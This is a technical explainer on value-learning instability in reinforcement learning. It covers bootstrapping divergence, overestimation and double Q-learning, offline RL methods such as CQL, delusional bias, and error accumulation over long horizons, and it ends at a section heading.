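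Runs with impossible value estimates generally scored worse. This is a correlation across settings, and heavy prioritisation or one-step targets could have hurt the scores in other ways. Some Q-learning runs had value estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Larger networks also achieved the best scores, even though they diverged more often under Q-learning.

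### What the remedies change

As a standard safeguard, DQN, like FQE, computes bootstrapped values with a separate copy of the network, called a target network. The copy stays frozen between refreshes, and van Hasselt and colleagues refreshed it every 2,500 actions. Because an update no longer changes its own target immediately, errors are less likely to compound. In the Atari experiments, the two methods that bootstrapped from a frozen copy were the most stable.

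In the two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence. If the frozen weight is 1, the target for state 1 is 1.98, and w settles there. At the next refresh the frozen weight becomes 1.98, and w rises to about 3.92. With a refresh every 100 updates and the same step size as before, w takes about 1,400 updates to grow by a factor of 11,500, compared with 100 updates without the target network.

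Kang proves a general version of this. A learner that fits each frozen target completely before refreshing the copy repeats the cycle of computing TD targets and projecting them back. With linear features and off-policy data, that cycle can still diverge, and if it converges, it only reaches the projected fixed point. Kang therefore recommends minimising a bias-corrected Bellman error instead of using bootstrapped updates, but that approach has its own problems with cancelling errors and missing transitions.

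Achiam and colleagues suggest that target networks mainly provide time for bad updates to average out or missing data to arrive. They also built an algorithm that acts on generalisation directly by cancelling the effects that transitions in a training batch have on one another. It trained stably on simulated robots without a target network, but it required a lot of computation.

**Gradient-TD methods.** Sutton and colleagues introduced these methods from 2008 onwards. They follow the true gradient of the squared distance between V and its projected targets ΠTV. In the two-state example with updates only at state 1, the distance is 0.98|w|, so gradient descent on its square moves w towards zero, whereas TD(0) moves it away. With linear features, gradient-TD methods can converge on off-policy data, using a second set of weights to avoid the double-sampling problem.

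But with off-policy data, the projected fixed point can itself be far from the true values. Suppose the step out of state 1 earns a reward of 1, so that the true values are 1 and 0, and state 2 supplies 96% of the data. The average TD update is then zero at w = −50, so even a method that converges to this point would produce value estimates of −50 and −100. The error bound for the fixed point does not apply here because it requires on-policy data. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had mostly not extended such methods to nonlinear networks, and that few practitioners had adopted them.

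**Normalisation.** Layer normalisation rescales the activity in a network layer to a standard range for each input, so one state cannot have much larger features than another. In the two-state example, this would make both features equal to 1. An update at state 1 would then change w by −0.01αw, and the estimates would shrink. The learner could no longer give the two states different values, though this limitation is much smaller with many features.

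Feature vectors of equal length do not guarantee stability. In Baird's example, all six already have the same length, and the weights still diverge. Normalisation inside a deep network does more than equalise lengths. PQN, a 2025 version of Q-learning, relies on it in place of both a target network and a replay buffer. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes PQN as stable and competitive with strong earlier agents, but reports that its scores and the size of its gradients both collapsed when its network was made deeper.

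### Controlled bootstrapping in 2026

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way an update can raise its own target. Suppose action a earns a positive reward in state s and leads to a similar state s′. Raising Q(s, a) also raises Q(s′, a), because the network gives similar states similar values. The maximum in the next target is then more likely to select a, which raises Q(s, a) further.

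If Q(s′, a) rises exactly as fast as Q(s, a), the estimate in this loop approaches a limit of r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 can therefore be valued at 100, as if it arrived at every step forever. In the two-state example, the estimate grows without limit because the target rises almost twice as fast as the estimate.

To break the loop, Chen and colleagues exclude the action just taken from the maximum whenever the transition earned a positive reward. They also cap the targets and train an ensemble of networks in which one member chooses the next action and another evaluates it. Finally, they reset any layer whose largest weights have grown far beyond the rest.

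They tested the full algorithm on Atari-100K, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 interactions with each game. On a scale where human performance is 1, the algorithm's median score was 1.045, compared with 0.917 for BBF, the strongest earlier method in their comparison. Its mean score was 1.799, lower than BBF's 2.247.

Chen and colleagues then tested the method on four games with individual parts removed. The rule against repeating a rewarded action clearly helped on only one of them, *Alien*. On the other three, the rule made little difference, and removing it sometimes helped slightly. Repeating an action is often correct, and then the rule makes the target too low. Resetting layers also clearly helped only on *Alien*, while larger ensembles helped on most of the four games. The benchmark results therefore support the combination of safeguards more than the rule itself.

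### What moving targets do to the network

Training can also go wrong while the values remain finite. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured how many independent features a Q-network uses. They recorded the activity of its last hidden layer for many state-action pairs and computed the effective rank, the number of independent directions that account for 99% of that activity's total strength. If the rank is low, the network represents different situations almost identically and cannot easily assign them different values.

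After an initial period of learning, the rank fell on Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. Atari networks trained on fixed datasets ended up using only 20 to 100 of 512 possible directions, and a dataset four times larger did not prevent the fall. When the agent collected its own data, more training steps per interaction made the rank fall sooner, and scores generally fell with it. In the grid world, the features also became steadily worse at fitting the optimal values, which Kumar and colleagues could compute exactly.

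Several controls narrowed down the cause:

- The rank still fell when the network evaluated one fixed policy, so neither a changing policy nor the maximum in Q-learning is necessary.
- It also fell with an offline algorithm designed to keep the policy close to the data, so a mismatch between the two is not a sufficient explanation.
- In the grid world, it fell even when each round of fitting started from a freshly initialised network.
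- It did not collapse when the network learned from Monte Carlo returns.

In the test with fresh networks, each network was trained from scratch on an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets. Earlier training could not have damaged it, so the loss must have passed from one round to the next through the targets. The comparison with Monte Carlo returns is the most direct evidence that bootstrapping was responsible.

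Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to gradient descent's tendency to learn strong patterns before weak ones. A network that stops training early gives slightly too little weight to the weak patterns, and its outputs become the next round's targets. In a simplified model, each round multiplies a pattern's strength by its own factor s and then adds the reward again. A pattern with s = 0.9 builds up towards 10 times its initial strength, while one with s = 0.1 reaches only about 1.1 times. The imbalance levels off when every s is below 1, so the model explains the direction of the change better than it explains a severe collapse. A second analysis, of deep linear networks, predicts that the loss continues near the solution, but only under further simplifying assumptions.

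To test whether low rank caused the poor scores, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty that kept the strengths of the different directions closer together. With small fixed datasets, the penalty improved DQN on all 16 Atari games they tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, it improved the median score of Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, by 20.6% but reduced that of DQN itself by 11.5%. They concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the underlying cause.

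A network can lose its plasticity, or ability to keep learning, even without bootstrapping. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained networks to classify images and periodically shuffled the labels, so the correct answers changed during training. With fixed labels, both shallow and deep networks learned well. After a shuffle, shallow networks partly recovered, but deep networks did not recover and their gradients shrank. When the team trained PQN with deeper networks, more neurons became inactive and the effective rank fell.

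They then added connections that carry information from the early layers directly to all later ones, and replaced the optimiser with one that accounts for the curvature of the loss. Together, the two changes improved PQN in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83%. The changes also restored the image classifiers' ability to adapt to new labels, and improved PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, in 84% of the games. Since neither change removes bootstrapping, much of the damage seems to depend on how well gradients travel through the network.

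Reusing data too much can add to the problem. Chen and colleagues found that more training steps per interaction made a few weights grow much larger than the others in their layer, although the networks partly recovered as new data arrived. On *Alien* and *Amidar*, four training steps per interaction worked better than one or two, but eight sometimes reduced the score.

The evidence is therefore stronger that bootstrapping reduces feature rank than that it reduces plasticity. Kumar and colleagues used controls to identify bootstrapped targets as a cause of rank loss in the tasks they tested. The image experiment shows that changing targets can stop a deep network from learning even when those targets come from outside the network, so bootstrapping is only one possible cause of lost plasticity. Neither study measured how much of the loss in a typical deep Q-learning run comes from bootstrapping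 and how much from the changing policy and data.

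## Overestimation from taking the maximum of uncertain values

The maximum in the Q-learning target adds another source of error, even when training is stable:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The learner doesn't know which next action is best, so it uses the highest of its estimates, which tends to be too high even if every estimate is right on average. If b is the action with the highest true value, the maximum estimate is never below Q(s′, b). Its expected value is therefore at least the expected value of Q(s′, b), which equals the true maximum because the estimates are right on average. It is strictly higher if errors sometimes make another action look better than b.

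Suppose that ten actions all have a true value of 0, and that their estimates have independent errors from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, an upward bias of that amount. With two actions, the bias is about 0.56. If one of the two has a true value 3 higher than the other, the bias falls to about 0.01, because the errors rarely change which action looks best.

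Bootstrapping can make the bias much larger. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, and new errors of the same size arise at every step and never average out. If the estimates are too high by B on average, the next targets will be too high by γ(B + 1.54). The bias stops growing when B = γ(B + 1.54), which gives B ≈ 152 at γ = 0.99.

The errors average out and Q-learning converges to the correct values if it has a separate table entry for each state and action and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. But this can take a very long time. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this with a simulated game of roulette, in which the learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or stop playing for a payoff of zero. With γ = 0.95 and a step size of 1/n on the nth update, Q-learning still valued every bet at between $22.63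 and $22.67 after 100,000 trials. At that step size, a bias that feeds back into the learner's own estimates shrinks roughly as n^−0.05, so more than half of an early bias remains after 100,000 updates. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60.

Taking the maximum can cause overestimation even when the errors aren't random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered m equally good actions whose errors average to zero across the actions. If the mean squared error is C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is 1/3 for ten actions and C = 1. They also fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states. The maximum over ten such fits was too high almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial, which matched every sample, produced larger overestimates because it was less accurate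 between the samples.

### When an overestimate changes the policy

Adding the same amount to every action value doesn't change how the actions rank, so the policy stays the same. Overestimation does harm when it is larger for some actions than for others.

This happens easily because the bias grows with the number of actions that look similar. Suppose that, without discounting, going left leads to a state with a single action worth 1, and going right leads to a state with ten actions worth 0 each. If the learner's estimates of these actions have independent standard normal errors, it will value left at 1 and right at 1.54 on average, so it will tend to go right. In the roulette game, the learner overvalued all the bets by nearly the same amount, and their ranking hardly mattered. The harm came from how it ranked walking away, the only option with no error, which it correctly valued at $0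 and therefore placed last.

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for both kinds of overestimate in DQN by comparing each network's value estimates with the discounted returns that its best policy actually earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested. In *Pong*, the overestimate was slight and the agent still played optimally. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, scores fell as the estimates rose far above the true values.

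### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

The maximum uses the same estimates to choose an action and to evaluate it, so an error that gets an action chosen also inflates its value. Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and trains them on separate experiences. Each update has four steps:

1. Pick one of the tables at random, say Q_A.
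2. Find the action a* with the highest value in Q_A(s′, ·).
3. Compute the target r + γQ_B(s′, a*), using the other table's estimate of that action.
4. Move Q_A(s, a) towards this target and leave Q_B unchanged.

In the example with ten equal actions, the error that made a* look best in Q_A has no effect on Q_B, so the average estimate is 0, the correct value. On the roulette problem, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning.

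If the actions differ in value, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the best one. Suppose that two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with standard normal errors. Q_A selects the better action 76% of the time, so the average estimate from Q_B is 0.76. Ordinary Q-learning would give an average of 1.20, so the underestimate here is slightly larger than the overestimate.

DQN's frozen target network already provides a second set of estimates, so Van Hasselt and colleagues built Double DQN, which selects the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the frozen copy. They changed nothing else and tested both versions on the 49 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. When each test started from a position in a human expert's game, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%.

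The effect varied by game. The score on *Road Runner* rose from 233% to 617%, while the score on *Centipede* fell from 63% to 21%. Double DQN was far more stable than DQN on *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, even though it still combined all three elements of the deadly triad. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation, rather than that combination alone, had caused DQN's instability on those two games.

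*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy. The frozen network is an older copy of the current one, so the two share many errors and are identical immediately after each refresh. In a tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the time between refreshes to reduce overestimation further. With that and two other changes, the median score from human starting positions reached 116.7%.

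Averaging several estimates also reduces the bias, but *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) points out that averaging never removes it completely. Averaging four independent estimates of each action's value would halve the errors in the ten-action example, reducing the bias from 1.54 to 0.77.

### Taking the smaller of two critics

A robot that can apply any amount of force at its joints has too many actions to compare one by one. Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to choose the action, and another, the critic, to estimate its value. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates more highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that this training produces the same upward bias without an explicit maximum.

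"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" reports clear overestimation in DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated robots. An experiment on one of the robots, Hopper, linked the overestimation to the actor. When the critic evaluated a fixed policy, its estimates settled at similar levels however quickly the target network followed the current one. When the actor was also learning from the critic, a target network that changed quickly made the estimates diverge. The actor had learned to choose an action that the critic overrated, and the next targets were then computed from that inflated value.

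Double DQN's remedy did little here, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks remain nearly the same. Fujimoto and colleagues instead trained two critics and used the lower estimate. Their algorithm, Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3), works as follows:

1. For the next state s′, the target copy of the actor proposes an action, and the algorithm adds a little random noise so that the target does not depend on a narrow peak in the critic's estimates.
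2. The target copies of both critics evaluate the action, and the algorithm keeps the smaller value.
3. Both critics move towards the same target, r + γ min(Q₁, Q₂).
4. After every second critic update, the actor moves towards actions that the first critic rates more highly, and all the target copies move slightly towards the current networks.

The table shows average returns near the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps each. All four versions include the added noise and the delayed actor updates.

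| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Double Q-learning with two actors | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN's target | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| No correction | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |

Taking the minimum made a large difference on three of the four robots and almost no difference on HalfCheetah. Its effect also depended on the rest of the algorithm. Without the noise and the delayed updates, it barely helped on Hopper and reduced the return on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470.

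Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can make the result too low, by an amount that varies between states. In a state with only one action, the smaller of two estimates with independent standard normal errors is too low by 0.56 on average. If one critic first picks the action it rates highest among ten equally good ones, its own estimate is too high by 1.54 on average, but the smaller of the two critics' estimates is too low by only 0.05, so the minimum nearly cancels the selection bias. If these errors recurred at every step with γ = 0.99, they would compound to underestimates of about 56 and 5. In practice, critics trained on the same data share some of their errors, so taking the minimum has a smaller effect.

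Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this risk because underestimates spread less easily than overestimates. A policy favors overrated actions and avoids underrated ones, so later targets are less likely to include an underestimate. But the agent then collects less of the data that would correct the underestimate. Underestimates can also change the policy. In the left-or-right example, the minimum would value going left at 0.44 on average, so the learner would tend to choose an option known to be worth exactly 0.5, even though going left is worth 1.

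Later algorithms try to adjust the size of the correction. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes WD3, which uses a weighted mixture of the two critics' minimum and their average. *Maxmin Q-learning* takes the minimum over several estimates, and the number of estimates controls the bias. The amount of overestimation varies with the state, so no fixed setting will be right everywhere. Even so, double Q-learning had become a default part of deep Q-learning by the time of *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021).

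### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that collects its own data can correct some overestimates by acting on them. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, receives less reward than it expected and lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so it cannot test its estimates this way.

Suppose that a state has ten available actions, but the data contain only one of them, which the learner correctly values at 1. The other nine are worth 0, and the network's guesses about them have standard normal errors. There is a 79% chance that at least one of these guesses exceeds 1. If one does, the maximum will select an action that the data never contain. More examples of the recorded action would not help. Researchers call this extrapolation error, because the network is estimating values outside the range of its data.

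In 2019 Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested how serious the problem is by training DDPG on data from another DDPG agent, using Hopper. They compared three kinds of dataset:

- everything that a highly exploratory agent had recorded over a million steps;
- the experience of an agent that was still learning, which both agents used for training as it arrived;
- a million transitions from a fully trained expert.

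In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The second comparison is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data. The main difference was that only one agent chose the actions in the data, so its mistakes produced the experience needed to correct them. The expert's data made the problem worse because they covered so few actions. The offline agent learned to prefer actions that the expert had never taken, and its value estimates diverged.

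Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) addresses this overestimation by restricting the choice of action. It first trains a generative model to produce actions like those recorded in similar states. It then samples several actions from this model, allows small adjustments to them, and selects the one with the highest estimated value. Taking the maximum can still select an overrated action, but only one that resembles those in the data. For the same reason, BCQ cannot find good actions that are unlike those in the data.

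Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the values instead. In its most common form, it adds this penalty to the usual squared TD error for each recorded state and action:

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over all actions a′, and a is the action recorded in the data. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it lowers the highest values most. The second term raises the value of the recorded action. Actions that are common in the data therefore gain value relative to the rest.

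The penalty can erase a large difference between the values of two actions. In an example with one state, two actions, fixed targets, α = 1 and a squared-error loss with a factor of ½, the data contain the first action 90% of the time, with a target of 0, and the second action 10% of the time, with a target of 4.44. The total loss is lowest when both actions have a value of 0.44, so the second action's apparent advantage disappears. If the data contained both actions equally often, a gap of 2.7 would remain. The penalty depends on how often an action appears and how high its value is, whether or not that value is correct. It protects the learner from an error in a rare action's target, but it can also hide a real improvement. If an action never appears in the data, no target counteracts the penalty, so its value in a table would fall without limit. In a neural network, the weights that the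 action shares with others restrain the fall.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) still lists policy constraints, uncertainty penalties and CQL among the main model-free offline methods. It also covers methods that continue training on new experience after an offline phase. These give the agent a chance to correct its value estimates for actions missing from the dataset.

### Choices that no policy can combine

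Taking the maximum can cause overestimation even without noise or missing data. Q-learning chooses the best next action separately at each state, but a network or a set of features may be unable to represent all those choices together. The target then includes rewards that no available policy can earn. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018).

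Their main example has four states, s₁ to s₄, two actions and no discounting. The action "continue" leads from each state to the next and ends the episode from s₄ with a reward of 2. The action "stop" ends the episode, except that in s₁ it earns 0.3 and leads to s₄ with probability 0.1. All other rewards are zero. The learner has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which determine all eight action values:

| State | Value of "continue" | Value of "stop" |
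|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.8w₁ | w₂ |
| s₂ | 0.8w₁ | 0 |
| s₃ | −w₁ | 0 |
| s₄ | −w₁ | w₂ |

Continuing in every state would earn 2, but the learner cannot represent that policy. The learner continues in s₂ only if w₁ is positive, and in s₃ only if w₁ is negative. The best policy it can represent stops in s₁ and continues in s₄ if it gets there, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 0.5 produce this policy.

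Q-learning moves away from those weights. The weights give continuing in s₃ a value of 2, so the target for continuing in s₂ is also 2, but the current value of continuing in s₂ is −1.6. The update raises w₁ to close this gap of 3.6. But raising w₁ lowers the value of continuing in s₃ and s₄, and if w₁ became positive, the learner would no longer continue in s₃. The target for s₂ depends on a choice in s₃ that is incompatible with continuing in s₂.

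When the learner explored by acting at random half the time, it converged to w₁ ≈ −0.235 and w₂ ≈ 0.279. In s₄, it therefore values "continue" at 0.235 and "stop" at 0.279, so it stops and earns only 0.3 overall. Lu and colleagues showed that Q-learning converges to the policy worth 0.5 if the target for s₂ uses the compatible choice in s₃, which is "stop". The features are the same in both cases, so they can't be the only cause of the loss. Double Q-learning doesn't solve the problem, because a second set of estimates with the same features has the same restrictions.

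The bias can also cause training on a more accurate objective to produce a worse policy. Lu and colleagues constructed a problem in which training with γ = 0 produced a better policy than training with γ = 1, even when they judged both policies without discounting. With γ = 0, the learner ignored future values, so its targets could not include an impossible combination of choices.

They then compared algorithms on small grid worlds with random features. With four features on a 4 × 4 grid, the standard methods produced a policy with zero value in nine of ten runs. With five features on a 5 × 5 grid, they did so in all ten. An algorithm that kept track of which choices were compatible came close to the best possible return. These were severe tests, since on the smaller grid four weights had to determine 64 action values.

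To remove the bias, that algorithm stores several values for each state and action, along with the choices each value depends on. It discards any value that depends on choices no setting of the weights can produce together. Checking this is quick with linear features but NP-hard for neural networks, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a less computationally demanding approximation for deep Q-learning, which penalises incompatible choices across training batches and searches over several Q-networks at once.

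Lu and colleagues argue that a larger network doesn't eliminate delusional bias, since any network of fixed size will be unable to represent some combinations of choices. That proves the bias is still possible, but a large network can represent many more combinations than two weights can, and they left open how often the bias affects learning in practice.

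## How bootstrapping errors accumulate over long tasks

An error in a bootstrapped value, such as the upward bias from taking a maximum, spreads to the estimates for earlier states. With one-step targets, each update passes the error back one state, just as it does correct information. The value estimate for the first state in a task of H steps therefore depends on a chain of about H estimates, each trained on the next.

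Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so a state H steps from the end has a true value of −H. The learner keeps a table of values that start at zero, and in each round it updates every entry using the previous round's values. After k rounds, the last k states have the correct values and all earlier states have a value of −k. Learning the correct values for a 4,096-step task therefore takes 4,096 rounds. With n-step targets, which add up n observed rewards before bootstrapping, each round corrects n more states, so 64-step targets need 64 rounds for the same task.

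### How small errors add up

A table of values can eventually match its targets exactly, but a neural network usually leaves a small error at every step of the task. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes these errors to limits on what the network can represent, unfinished optimisation and the lag of the target network. Without discounting, the value error at a state is the sum of the Bellman errors from that state to the end of the task.

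If every estimate is 0.1 above its target, the first state of a 1,000-step task will be overvalued by 100. With 50-step targets and the same error per estimate, only 20 errors add up, so the first state is overvalued by 2. Discounting also limits the total, to 10 at γ = 0.99, but it makes a reward 1,000 steps away almost worthless. Raising γ to 0.999 preserves more of that reward's value, but the total rises to about 63.

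Errors with random signs partly cancel. If each of 1,000 errors is independently +0.1 or −0.1, the typical error at the first state is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. The mean squared training loss is 0.01 whether the signs are random or all the same.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, every reward is negative and the network shrinks its values slightly towards zero, so the errors all have the same sign. Suppose each estimate ends up 0.1% closer to zero than its target. The first state in the 4,096-step task then has a value of about −982 instead of −4,096, as if the learner had used a discount factor of 0.999. With 64-step targets, the same shrinkage gives about −3,966.

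### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues tested this account on a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). The lock has H states in a row, with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one returns it to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end.

Small value errors matter here because a wrong action in the first state wastes only one step. With 4,096 states, the two actions in the first state have values of about −4,096 and −4,097. The 0.1% shrinkage would reduce this difference from 1 to about 0.017, so a small additional error could reverse their ranking. With 64-step targets, the difference would still be about 0.94 if all the recorded actions after the first are correct.

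Park and colleagues trained one-step and 64-step versions of DQN on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The training data covered every state and action evenly, so the learner did not have to explore. One-step DQN's success rate fell faster as the lock grew longer. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's values were much less accurate, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates gave little or no improvement.

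The comparison used conditions that suited both versions. One-step DQN trained on individual transitions, because it did worse on the 64-step data. Each 64-step sequence contained either only correct actions or only wrong ones, so a correct first action was never followed by a mistake. The experiment therefore isolates the benefit of a shorter chain but does not measure the harm from following a flawed policy.

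### A billion transitions of robot data

Park and colleagues then tested whether learners could solve long robot tasks in simulation if given more data. They used four tasks from the OGBench suite: moving eight cubes to target positions, solving light puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Scripted policies collected up to a billion transitions per task by moving around, pressing buttons or placing cubes at random. The learners received exact states instead of images, and the researchers removed some test goals that might have required unfamiliar behaviour.

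Four standard methods were the starting point. Flow BC only imitates the data. IQL learns values without evaluating actions outside the data, and CRL learns them without bootstrapping. SAC+BC is an actor-critic method that keeps its actions close to those in the data.

The other methods shorten the task in some way. N-step SAC+BC uses 25-step targets for the puzzles and 50-step targets elsewhere. Hierarchical flow BC and HIQL split the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that tries to reach it. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues introduced, combines both ideas:

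1. A high-level policy proposes 32 subgoals, based on where the collecting policy went over the next 25 or 50 steps.
2. A value function trained with n-step targets rates the subgoals, and the algorithm selects the best.
3. A low-level policy imitates the recorded actions that led to similar subgoals.

Double SHARSA also uses a value function to choose among several low-level actions. The table shows percentage success rates near the end of training. The cube and puzzle results use a billion transitions, and the maze results use 10 million.

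| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| IQL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| CRL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 84 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| N-step SAC+BC | 0 | 71 | 36 | 82 |
| Hierarchical flow BC | 27 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| HIQL | 22 | 10 | 10 | 67 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 65 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 85 |

More data did not help SAC+BC on the 20-button puzzle. It scored 17% with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. It usually reached one of the five test goals and never reached the other four.

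The comparison between SAC+BC and its n-step version is the most informative about bootstrapping, because both used the same networks and data. Longer targets raised the score on both puzzles and in the maze, although Park and colleagues separately tuned how strongly each method was pulled towards recorded actions. The benefit also depended on having enough data. With only a million transitions, n-step SAC+BC scored 0% on the 20-button puzzle, below the one-step version.

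The cube results have a different explanation. Longer targets made no difference there, and the highest score came from hierarchical flow BC, which has no value function. Park and colleagues say such gains come from the policy, because a single network struggles to map every state and distant goal to the right action, and subgoals simplify that mapping. SHARSA's score on the cubes also fell from 36% to 21% when the dataset grew from 100 million transitions to a billion.

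Park and colleagues tried to improve SAC+BC in nine other ways, including networks with up to 591 million parameters, Transformers, more critics, larger batches and five times as much training. Some changes helped in the maze, but across the four tasks none was as effective as shortening the horizon. The largest network took eight days to train, and the researchers could not rule out that a larger one would do better.

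None of the methods mastered all four tasks. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park notes that n-step targets and two-level policies reduce error accumulation only by a constant factor. With 50-step targets, a 1,000-step task involves a chain of 20 bootstrapped estimates, but a 100,000-step task still involves 2,000.

### Mistakes in the recorded actions

A longer target includes more of the recorded actions, along with any mistakes among them. Suppose the learner is estimating the value of acting correctly on the 4,096-state lock, but a 64-step target includes one wrong action at state 2,000. The mistake sends the agent back to the start, so the target is about 2,000 too low. Longer training does not remove this error, because the target measures the value of a worse sequence of actions.

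Xu and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in an approximate formula for the first state:

(value error)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

L is the mean squared training error, and A is the average value lost per recorded action, counting only the actions after the first in each target. The formula assumes that training errors have random signs and that the losses from recorded actions add up.

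With H = 1,000 and L = 1, one-step targets give an error of about 32. 50-step targets reduce the error to about 11 if the recorded actions lose 0.01 each on average, but raise it to about 98 if they lose 0.1 each. The best target length therefore depends on the quality of the data and can differ between parts of a trajectory.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) argues that shortening the horizon can also remove information that no amount of data restores. In one example, a greedy action earns 1 at each step but triggers a large penalty after the learner's window ends. If the window has ten steps and the penalty is 100, always acting greedily earns 10 within the window and −90 overall. Acting patiently earns 0, but a learner that counts only rewards within the window will choose the greedy policy.

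In another example, the first action determines the final reward, but every training segment begins after that action and ends before the reward. The segments look the same whichever action came first, so the learner cannot identify the better first action from them. Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy.

These results apply to learners that ignore everything outside the segment, but an n-step target also includes an estimate of the value at the end of the segment. In the first example, that estimate can carry the penalty back to earlier states if the data include the penalty and the state records whether the agent has acted greedily. Nidadala and Guthi present their argument as a limit on n-step methods too, but their proofs do not cover targets that bootstrap.

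### Extending only some targets

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, decides separately for each recorded action whether to follow it. Starting from a one-step target, it proceeds as follows:

1. It samples several actions for the next state from a model that imitates the collecting policy.
2. It compares the critic's value for the recorded action with the highest value among the samples.
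3. If the recorded action is at least as good, the target continues through it and the test repeats at the following state. Otherwise, the target bootstraps there.

Xu and colleagues tested HQL on locks with 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 states. The data consisted of sequences of up to 64 steps, with 100 sequences for each initial state and action. After the first step, they randomly replaced correct actions with wrong ones at rates from 0 to 2.2%. At the highest rate, only about 25% of full-length sequences had no such mistake.

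When the data contained no mistakes, the error of one-step TD after a million updates was about a thousand times as large on the longest lock as on the shortest. The 64-step version avoided this growth, but its error rose sharply once the data contained mistakes. HQL also avoided the growth on clean data, and it had a lower error than either method at every length when the data contained mistakes.

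Adding up equal errors cannot explain a thousandfold increase. The longest lock had eight times as many states as the shortest, so the error should have grown by a factor of about 3 if the signs were random and about 8 if they were all the same. Slow learning may explain some of the rest. With the target-network settings that Xu and colleagues list, each link adds a delay of about 200 updates, so correct values would need roughly 820,000 updates to cross the longest lock. Slow learning is a less likely explanation for Park and colleagues' result, because they trained for five million updates.

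On six OGBench tasks, Xu and colleagues trained each method on recorded data and then let it collect more. HQL's average success rate was 74%, compared with 49% for 8-step TD. Multi-step targets without HQL's test did worst. Long-horizon Q-learning, introduced in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026), reached 62%. It keeps one-step targets but adds a penalty when the estimates violate bounds based on multi-step returns.

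In these tasks, about 77% of HQL's targets stopped after one step, 17% stopped after two, and none went beyond six. A chain of 1,000 steps would therefore still have around 700 links. Xu and colleagues conclude that HQL works by choosing which targets to extend, so its scores provide little evidence about the benefit of a much shorter chain. HQL also relies on the critic to evaluate the recorded actions, and an inaccurate critic can rate a bad action as good.

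### Whether missing data explain the failures

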